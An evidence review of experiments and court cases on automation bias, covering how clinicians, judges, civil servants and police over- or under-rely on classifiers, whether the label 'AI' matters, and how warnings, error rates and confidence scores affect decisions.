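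A University of Siena study comes closest to testing whether the reputation of AI in general makes people trust particular AI tools more. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of how well AI performs on language and reasoning tasks, or a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated six imaginary AI systems for use in insurance, medicine or personal relationships. People who had just read about AI's abilities did not trust these systems significantly more than people who had read the recipe.

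This is weak evidence against the argument, since participants found the text about performance the hardest to follow, and even those who read the recipe presumably already had opinions about AI. People with a better opinion of AI trusted the systems more, as the argument predicts, though this is only a correlation. People also trusted systems that make recommendations more than systems that generate content, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from the hype about generative AI. Together with Chacon and colleagues' result, this suggests that chatbots may not have a good enough reputation to raise trust in classifiers that share the name "AI", at least among people who take part in online experiments.

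### What remains of the supposed mechanism

The results look less contradictory once they are sorted by what the researchers changed and what they measured.

| What changed | Impressions | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun | "AI" seems more competent than "statistical model" (Langer and colleagues), but not better at thirteen named tasks | Lower for "AI" when it evaluates staff (Langer and colleagues) and among shoppers (Washington State University) | No change when a statistical model is called "AI" (Leffrang and Mueller); higher for "algorithm" than for "chatbot" (Chacon and colleagues) |
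| Human-like wording | Almost no change in views of AI (Hou and colleagues); "trustworthy" AI seems more caring (Dorsch and Deroy) | No overall preference (Inie and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Claims of sophistication or ability | People expect better results (von Felten and colleagues) | No significant change (Chu and colleagues; Guidi and colleagues) | Higher for an "advanced" model (Chu and colleagues) |

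The evidence reasonably supports the first step in the critics' account, that the name leads people to believe a system is generally competent. People credit "artificial intelligence" with more competence and flexibility than a "sophisticated statistical model", though they think as highly of a "computer program" as of "artificial intelligence".

None of the experiments directly tested whether the name leads people to mistake a score for a judgement, for instance by asking them whether the system had considered a fact missing from its formula. The closest evidence comes from the ratings of human likeness, which included the statement that the system makes decisions in a similar way to people. "Artificial intelligence" scored higher than most terms on that scale, but participants generally disagreed with such statements. That makes it doubtful that many people consciously think of AI as a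 colleague who has considered the case. They might still act as if they did, as Deroy's idea of half-understood beliefs suggests.

The last step, from that mistake to accepting a flag without checking it, has the least support. The one experiment that put the name "AI" on a statistical model found no change in how much people followed its advice, and none of these studies recorded whether people looked at other evidence before deciding. Reliance did change when researchers swapped "chatbot" for "algorithm" or described a model as advanced. Trust and reliance also seem only loosely linked. Chu and colleagues found that reliance changed without a significant change in trust, while Leffrang and Mueller found that perceptions changed but reliance did not.

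### Paid volunteers and invented tools

Most of the participants were paid volunteers from research recruitment websites such as Prolific, and most of the rest were students. None of the researchers set out to recruit doctors, judges or police officers. Professionals might pay less attention to a name because they know the task, or more because their employer has endorsed the tool. Participants also had nothing at stake, since overtrusting an imaginary legal tool, for example, has no effect on a real defendant.

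Participants usually saw the name once, for a few minutes. As Hou and colleagues point out, an effect too small to detect after one reading could still build up over years of exposure, or matter because so many people read about AI. That would fit Tucker's claim about how a whole society has learned to talk. But in many of these studies, people knew almost nothing about the system except its name or a short description. A nurse also has training, colleagues' opinions and the tool's past alarms to go on, so the name may matter less at work than in an experiment. Langer and colleagues expect the name's influence to shrink when people have specific information, such as how often the system was right in tests.

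Some of the evidence also predates ChatGPT. Langer and colleagues published their results in April 2022, seven months before its release. Their participants may have associated "artificial intelligence" with films or voice assistants, whereas people today are more likely to think of a chatbot they have used. Competence ratings could now be higher or lower.

The groups were also small. In Langer and colleagues' second experiment, each combination of term and task had only 40 to 48 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations but not much less. If a name led one nurse in twenty to follow a wrong flag, it could do harm in a large hospital, but a study of that size would almost certainly miss the effect.

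## How far people follow classifiers that are wrong

Doctors and judges know their jobs and answer for their mistakes, so a wrong classifier might mislead them less than it would mislead volunteers in experiments on what classifiers are called. Most tests of this come from medicine, which accounts for 149 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Doctors in such studies usually know the tool as AI, so the results can show how much overreliance there is, but not how much of it comes from the name.

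### Wrong suggestions in medicine

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

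These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. Nobody read the images without the system, so the 60-point gap among the least experienced radiologists combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged the lack of unaided readings as a limitation, according to the trade site Diagnostic Imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the system was also simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real product.

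Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without a model's predictions. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model, and then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3.

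So a biased prediction did almost four times as much harm as an ordinary one did good. If the same effects held in a hospital, the model would do more harm than good once more than about one in five predictions were biased, because 0.80 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.20 × 11.3.

The largest recent effect comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from England's NHS screening programme to read 60 cases alone, and then again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool would miss 14 cancers and raise 14 false alarms. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the tool.

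Among women for whom the tool raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 21% when reading alone and 39% with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the tool marked three areas. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there when working alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool's highest score for that image was 35 out of 100, which is low and may have reassured them.

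Both changes could also have happened because the readers became less willing to call women back in the second round, so automation bias may not explain the whole drop. Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes, which paused on fewer spots per second on the missed cancers when the tool was in use (0.44, down from 0.47). Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the missed cancers to this change, but it seems too small to account for a drop of 32 points by itself.

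A doctor can give the same wrong answer as a tool without having got it from the tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure this. In 140 consultations, doctors could see the program's suggested diagnosis. It was wrong in 51 of them, and the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). In another 120 consultations, the program ran but doctors couldn't see its suggestion. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%). Seeing the suggestion therefore explains at most the 17-point difference, and with so few cases even that could be due to chance.

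Still, the general finding is hard to doubt. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, and reports that wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten studies. The size of the effect varies widely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the tool was wrong and rose by 13.4 when it was right.

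### Right suggestions that doctors ignore

Other doctors follow classifiers too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without a classifier's probabilities. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of them, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them, but their average performance did not improve. Their diagnoses improved only when the classifier was confident, and got worse when it was unsure.

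Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists made two mistakes. One was "automation neglect", giving the classifier's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. By itself, this would waste some of the prediction's benefit but could not make a diagnosis worse on average. The other was treating the prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both drew on the same X-ray.

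Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the image, and a shadow on it leads a radiologist to put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The classifier responds to the same shadow and also reports 80%. If it has picked up nothing else, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds instead:

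4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%

A classifier can therefore make radiologists overconfident even though they generally give it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the classifier alone.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found automation neglect in a separate experiment and again in the radiologists' data. Its estimates also suggest that people give AI more weight the more accurate they believe it is. This complicates the case against the name "AI", because if the name makes people think a tool is more accurate, it could help some of those who underweight a good classifier to use it better.

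Dermatologists seem even more reluctant. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether the skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, first alone and then after seeing a tool's answer. The dermatologists knew the tool was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five images. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%. The table shows the cases in which either the dermatologist's first answer or the tool's was right, but not both.

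| At first | Dermatologist ended up with the tool's answer | Dermatologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, dermatologist wrong (1,384 cases) | 139 (10%) | 1,245 (90%) |
| Tool wrong, dermatologist right (569 cases) | 82 (14%) | 487 (86%) |

Rejecting right advice cost these dermatologists 1,245 correct answers, and following wrong advice cost them 82. If they had adopted the tool's answer every time, they would have been right in 79% of cases. They weren't good at telling the two kinds of advice apart either, since they gave way to the tool slightly more often when it was wrong. (The scoring makes them look a little more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist could move some way towards the right answer without getting credit for it.)

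*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar imbalance in a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners made a wrong diagnosis despite a correct suggestion from the tool, while a correct suggestion led them to fix a wrong first diagnosis in only 8%.

### After years of use

Experiments last an hour or two, but a hospital may use a tool for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data on 117,063 scans to follow 389 radiologists at a large health system as it introduced a neural network that detects blood clots in the lungs. When the network finds a clot, it puts an orange alert on the scan and moves it to the top of the queue.

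Radiologists agreed with the classifier on 97% of the scans it cleared and 84% of its flags. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the rate may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or because they developed automation bias.

To know which, we would need the tool's positive predictive value in that hospital. Radiologists who accept 88 of every 100 flags could be making no mistakes if 88 flags are right, but they must be accepting at least 18 wrong ones if only 70 are. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospital introduced the tool, which is reassuring, but only a great many missed or wrongly diagnosed clots would change them noticeably.

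Radiologists also varied widely around this average. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been using the tool well. The radiologists who accepted the most flags, 91%, hovered the mouse over about a quarter of the tool's alerts. Those who hovered over very few alerts and those who hovered over nearly half both accepted 81%. Some doctors may therefore be rejecting flags without checking them, which draws less criticism than accepting them unchecked but can also harm patients.

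Wang and Baiocchi propose a way to measure such changes, by separating what a tool does on first use from what it does once people are used to it:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

If a tool raises the share of correct diagnoses by 3 points when doctors first use it, but the share then falls by 5 points as they gradually stop checking its output, the net effect is a loss of 2 points. A short trial would measure only the initial gain. Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review dealt with repeated exposure.

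An earlier generation of mammography software was called "computer-aided detection", a name that does not mention intelligence. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals adopted it widely, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

### Judges and officials

Judges appear to follow risk scores less than critics often assume. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published in 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. Across about 1,900 cases, a judge saw the scores in a randomly chosen subset. Seeing them had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were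 hints that the judge became more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men with high scores.

The trial involved only one judge, and another might have reacted differently. Seeing scores in some cases might also have changed the judge's decisions in cases without them, which would hide an effect. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, though the test may have been too weak. In a later analysis of the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores did not make the judge's cash bail decisions significantly more accurate. They also found that following the algorithm alone would have made those decisions less accurate, which suggests the judge was right not to defer to it.

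Elsewhere, judges' departures from the scores have done less good. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk, and used the scores less over time. Reoffending did not clearly fall. Departing from the scores is underreliance if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge may have good reasons, unrelated to prediction, to be lenient to a 19-year-old.

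*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) compares bail judges with the algorithm in the cases where the judges overrode it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A rule that made every judge follow the scores more closely would improve most judges' predictions but worsen those of the best judges.

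The main evidence for public administration comes from three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. The experiments tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction despite warning signs from other sources, and whether they follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. The first, with 605 people, compared an algorithm's prediction with the same prediction from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when it agreed with a stereotype about a group.

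The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and their choices did not show the effect of stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the timing mattered, because a scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. If they are right, the civil servants might become less cautious as memory of the scandal fades.

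The experiments found "no automation bias" only in the sense that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. They may still have deferred too much to both. The officials whose mistakes cause most concern, such as police officers who arrest somebody after a wrong face match, also work under conditions very different from those of an online survey.

### Equal trust, unequal results

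Asking nurses how much they trust a screening tool could badly mislead a hospital that wants to reduce overreliance on it. Suppose three nurses each judge the same 100 patients, first alone and then with the tool's advice. Alone, each nurse is right on 70 patients, and the tool is right on 80. Each nurse disagrees with the tool on 30 patients, and the tool is right on 20 of those. All three nurses rate their trust in the tool at 5 out of 10 and follow it in 15 of the 30 disagreements.

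| | Right advice followed (out of 20) | Wrong advice followed (out of 10) | Patients judged correctly (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Nurse B | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Nurse C | 5 | 10 | 65 |

Nurse A does better with the tool than either the nurse or the tool does alone. Nurse C does worse with the tool than without it, by following all the wrong advice and rejecting most of the right advice. Nurse C would improve by ignoring the tool, which would give 70 correct answers, and would improve even more by always following it, which would give 80. Nurse A would do worse by trusting the tool either more or less, so no campaign to raise or lower trust could help both nurses.

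Too little reliance can also leave patients worse off than before the hospital bought the tool. If the hospital saved money by removing a second nurse who checked the first one's judgements, and the remaining nurse ignores the tool, nobody catches the mistakes the second nurse used to catch.

Doctors who trust a tool more are more likely to accept its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Küper and colleagues' study showed this in dermatologists. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to make 30 diagnoses each with a simulated assistant and to rate their trust in it after every case. Doctors switched to 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. These were small groups of about 20 doctors, and the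 researchers did not assign trust at random, so something else, such as a run of difficult cases, may have affected both trust and reliance.

People can accept advice even when they sense it is bad. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study mainly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The study suggests that people may do this because a recommendation seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. Because reported trust may not match what people do, Raees and Papangelis argue for measuring decisions case by case. However, 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, so the best measures have mostly been applied to the people least relevant here.

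### Inexperience, haste and seeing the advice first

Of the conditions that lead people to follow a wrong classifier, inexperience has the most evidence. That evidence includes Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, including some on which the tool raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers called those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. In the 2025 X-ray study, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the tool was wrong, twice as much as for participants as a whole.

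Experience doesn't fully protect people from following a wrong classifier, however, as the NHS readers showed. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of whether experts follow AI less than non-experts do. Five found that they do, and five found no clear relationship. Resisting AI can also hurt experts, because they reject correct advice too. In the same review, six studies found that non-experts gained more from AI than experts did, two found the opposite, and nine found no difference.

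There is much less evidence on time pressure. One study in the review found that a time limit lowered clinicians' accuracy when they worked alone but not when they had AI, because they relied on the AI to make up for the lost time. That is good if the tool is right, but a hurried nurse would rely just as much on a poor tool. The review cites no trial that tested time pressure and a poor tool together.

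Seeing the tool's answer first also seems to increase agreement with it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) showed 278 Americans AI-written summaries of product reviews along with the reviews themselves, and the summaries had more influence when people read them first. Participants also tended to underestimate that influence, so asking operators whether a tool has swayed them may not reveal much.

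Pesapane wants trainee radiologists to form their own reading before they look at the AI's output. But in the only study Jackson and colleagues found that tested the order, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement. These positions are compatible because seeing the advice first makes people follow it more, which helps when the tool is better than they are and hurts when it is worse.

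According to Jackson and colleagues, clinicians in one study agreed with AI more when it recommended an action than when it only described the situation. Clinicians may therefore agree more with a screen that reads "order a second test" than with one that reads "high risk", even if both are based on the same score.

### Is the name a cause?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating how the name "AI" affects professionals. The researchers gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians, radiologists included, less accurate under either label, even though the radiologists rated advice labelled "AI" as lower in quality.

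In two other studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. Together with the Dutch experiments, this suggests that professionals do not defer to AI more than to a colleague, and sometimes defer to it less. These results count against the idea that the word "AI" makes experts more likely to follow advice.

Presentation can still increase reliance. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 experiment, compared people using an AI presented as socially intelligent with people using a neutral version. The first group switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 32% of cases, compared with 24% in the neutral group. They also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one more often, in 39% of cases compared with 26%. But the presentation changed several things at once, so the result can't be attributed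 to any one word.

None of these studies answers the critics' question directly, because none compares "AI" with a plainer name for the same classifier. Leffrang and Mueller's experiment, in which the label did not change reliance, is still the closest test. Repeating Gaube and colleagues' experiment with "statistical model" as a third label would extend that test to doctors who receive advice that is sometimes wrong.

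## Whether warnings, error rates and confidence scores change decisions

A hospital that wants its nurses to follow fewer wrong flags from a classifier can put a warning on the screen, show the error rate, attach a confidence score to each flag, or have nurses record their own judgement before they see the classifier's output. None of these requires replacing or renaming the classifier. Written warnings are the cheapest option, and American courts and police forces already use them.

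### The cautions in *State v. Loomis*

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing in 2016, it required every report containing a score to list these cautions:

- The developer has used trade secrecy to avoid revealing how the program weighs facts or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
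- Some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer designed it to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five are reasons for doubt, but none includes an error rate. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. The caution about group data applies to every probabilistic classifier, so it doesn't help a judge distinguish a good one from a bad one. The court discussed several validation studies and could have required the figures, but it may not have been well placed to write a better warning. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the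 court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution on 878 Americans with jury experience. They used 50 past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, and asked participants whether to grant bail. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings into plain language or adding that the machine's predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference.

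People can easily change their estimate of a risk without changing their decision. For example, someone who would refuse bail to any defendant with a risk above 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 62%.

Combining strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers made participants significantly less likely to follow the advice. However, they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth.

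A smaller online experiment also found no clear benefit. People who saw COMPAS scores with the caution about minority offenders predicted reoffending correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for people who saw the scores alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These participants were not judges, and neither experiment was about sentencing. A judge might take a warning from the state's highest court more seriously, or stop noticing it after seeing it in many reports. But a warning that a prediction may be wrong is of little use to someone who cannot check the prediction. Judges share this difficulty with the participants, because nobody at a bail hearing can check whether a defendant will reoffend.

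### When a lead becomes an arrest

A face-matching program compares a photograph, often a frame from a security camera, with a database and returns the faces most like it. Police officers can check a match by asking where the suspect was at the time of the crime. In 2019 Detroit's police department adopted a policy, quoted by the ACLU of Maryland, under which a result was an investigative lead and "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". Clearview AI, which sells face matching to police, includes a disclaimer about reliability in its search results, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

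Detroit's best-known wrongful arrest isn't evidence that the disclaimer failed, because the city had no policy on face recognition when it ran the search. Officers arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020 because a face recognition program had wrongly matched him to the thief. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes his lawsuit, which alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application.

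Porcha Woodruff's arrest is better evidence. In February 2023, more than three years after Detroit adopted its disclaimer, officers arrested her for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail (Insurance Journal, 2025).

In both cases, and in the other known wrongful arrests in Detroit, police showed a witness a photo lineup that included the person the program had picked. The policy called for corroboration, but the witness's choice is not independent of the match. When a face-matching program is wrong, it returns an innocent person who resembles the culprit, and witnesses are especially likely to choose such a person. Detectives who count the match and the witness's choice as independent evidence make the same mistake as the radiologists who treated a classifier's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

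Williams and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the main ones:

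- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a face match alone.
- A match and a lineup together are never enough for an arrest warrant. A detective must document independent evidence, and two supervisors must sign off.
- Witnesses see one photograph at a time, may not learn that a program picked anybody, and must state how confident they are.
- The search form must record the quality of the image. It must also record how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up.
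- Police must review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors if there was no other evidence.

Counting the other photographs of a person in the database helps test a match. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the program returns only one, the five it didn't return are evidence against the match. Most of these rules also don't depend on how much a detective trusts the software, since even a detective who is certain that the program is right can't get a warrant without other evidence.

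Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), blamed both the technology and how Detroit's police had used it. He said they had treated it like a magic bullet instead of a lead.

Later reporting suggests that the problem is widespread. The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by face recognition without other evidence. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, most had also failed to gather basic information such as alibis. In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) then reported on another man, and *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described police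 there treating lists of candidates as grounds for arrest.

Some of these officers apparently knew the warning and acted against it, so a clearer disclaimer would not have told them anything new. According to the complaint quoted by Biometric Update, an officer who had arrested Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there had been none.

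A warning can also fail to reach the person who makes the decision. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a page about a brief supporting the defendant in a murder case, describes a Cleveland detective who had been warned that a face recognition search result was only a lead. In his application for a search warrant, he didn't mention face recognition and told the judge only that police had "received an identification". The trial judge later threw out the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

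Police dispute some of these accounts. Robert Dillon, whom officers arrested for allegedly trying to lure a child, told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Police replied that two witnesses had also picked out his photograph, Biometric Update reported, but the Detroit cases show how weak such corroboration can be. Courts have also been divided. In August 2025, a judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against an officer because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

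In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit proceed. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, alleges that a detective relied on a face match alone, although department policy allowed matches to be used only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge was limiting the use of face matching but still called its output a conclusion, although such programs generally only score how alike two faces are.

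These cases show that a disclaimer can fail, but not how often. The number of arrests that disclaimers have prevented is unknown, because there is no lawsuit when a detective reads the warning, checks an alibi and drops a suspect. The cases also can't show that the name "AI" caused the overtrust, since "match" may be the more misleading word.

### Stating the error rate

Telling operators how often a tool is wrong has had better results in experiments, at least when they can check its answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI diagnosed 50 of 60 pictures correctly, and the ten it got wrong all had the same mixture of cells.

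| What students read about the AI | Errors on the ten pictures it got wrong | Their later estimate of its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 22% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 35% |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 27% |

Students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing, and the difference was statistically significant in the second half of the task. The group that read "80% correct" didn't differ significantly from either of the others. So the experiment supports stating the error rate, but doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

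The students who had read nothing about accuracy gave the closest estimates of the true error rate, which was 17%, yet they copied the most mistakes. Ignorance of the error rate therefore can't explain their errors. The sentence about wrong recommendations may have worked mainly by reminding students to look at the picture.

A second experiment fits that explanation. Vicente and Matute gave 198 people either a general statement that such systems can reduce human error, or the same statement followed by a warning that they can be biased and make mistakes. The warning contained no figures, but people who read it got about 17% of the critical pictures wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. Both groups had learned the AI's mistake and kept making it after the researchers switched the AI off, but the warned group still made fewer errors, about 14% compared with 28%.

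The warning reduced the harm from a biased AI but did not eliminate it. In a third experiment, people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

In the tissue experiments, anyone could see which colour was more common, which is probably why the general warning worked there but failed in the bail experiment. It also meant that people hardly ever needed the advice and lost nothing by doubting it, so these experiments can't show whether warnings make people reject good advice. A nurse reading a patient's record is between these two situations, since the record may contain evidence against a flag but won't settle the diagnosis.

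Earlier research is mixed on whether it matters if an AI's performance is described by its accuracy or its error rate. Vicente and Matute report that, in a study by Kim and Song, people who had seen either figure ("80% accuracy" or "a 20% error rate") trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who had seen none. However, a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid.

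Much of this work starts from a 2019 paper by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change once they had seen the model perform. A published error rate should therefore most influence operators who get little feedback, such as judges.

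It is sensible to rely more on a more accurate tool, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong. Professionals don't always act on the figure either. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study knew how accurate their tool was, but when they disagreed with a correct answer, they still rejected it most of the time. An error rate may be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool than to someone assessing a single case.

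### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a tool's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right in a given case. It should help more than an overall error rate, because it can show the operator which cases are doubtful. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people who saw such scores adjusted their trust to them, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

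Suppose a tool assesses 100 patients. It is confident about 60 of them and right about 54 of those. It is unsure about the other 40 and right about 24. A nurse who can judge 28 of those 40 correctly should follow the tool when it is confident and rely on personal judgement when it isn't:

54 + 28 = 82 correct

Following the tool every time would give 78, so the score has prevented four wrong decisions. But whatever makes the tool unsure, such as a blurred image or a missing test result, often makes the case hard for the nurse too. If the nurse judges only 24 of the 40 correctly, the total is:

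54 + 24 = 78 correct

The nurse has trusted the tool in exactly the right cases, but the result is no better than following it every time. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that calibrated trust helps only if the person has knowledge the model lacks.

Something similar seems to happen with professionals. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse with the classifier's probabilities than without them when its predictions were uncertain, although doctors should contribute most in those cases.

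Confidence scores can also do harm by discouraging the operator from checking the six cases where the tool is confident and wrong. If the scores are badly calibrated, there will be more such cases than the operator expects.

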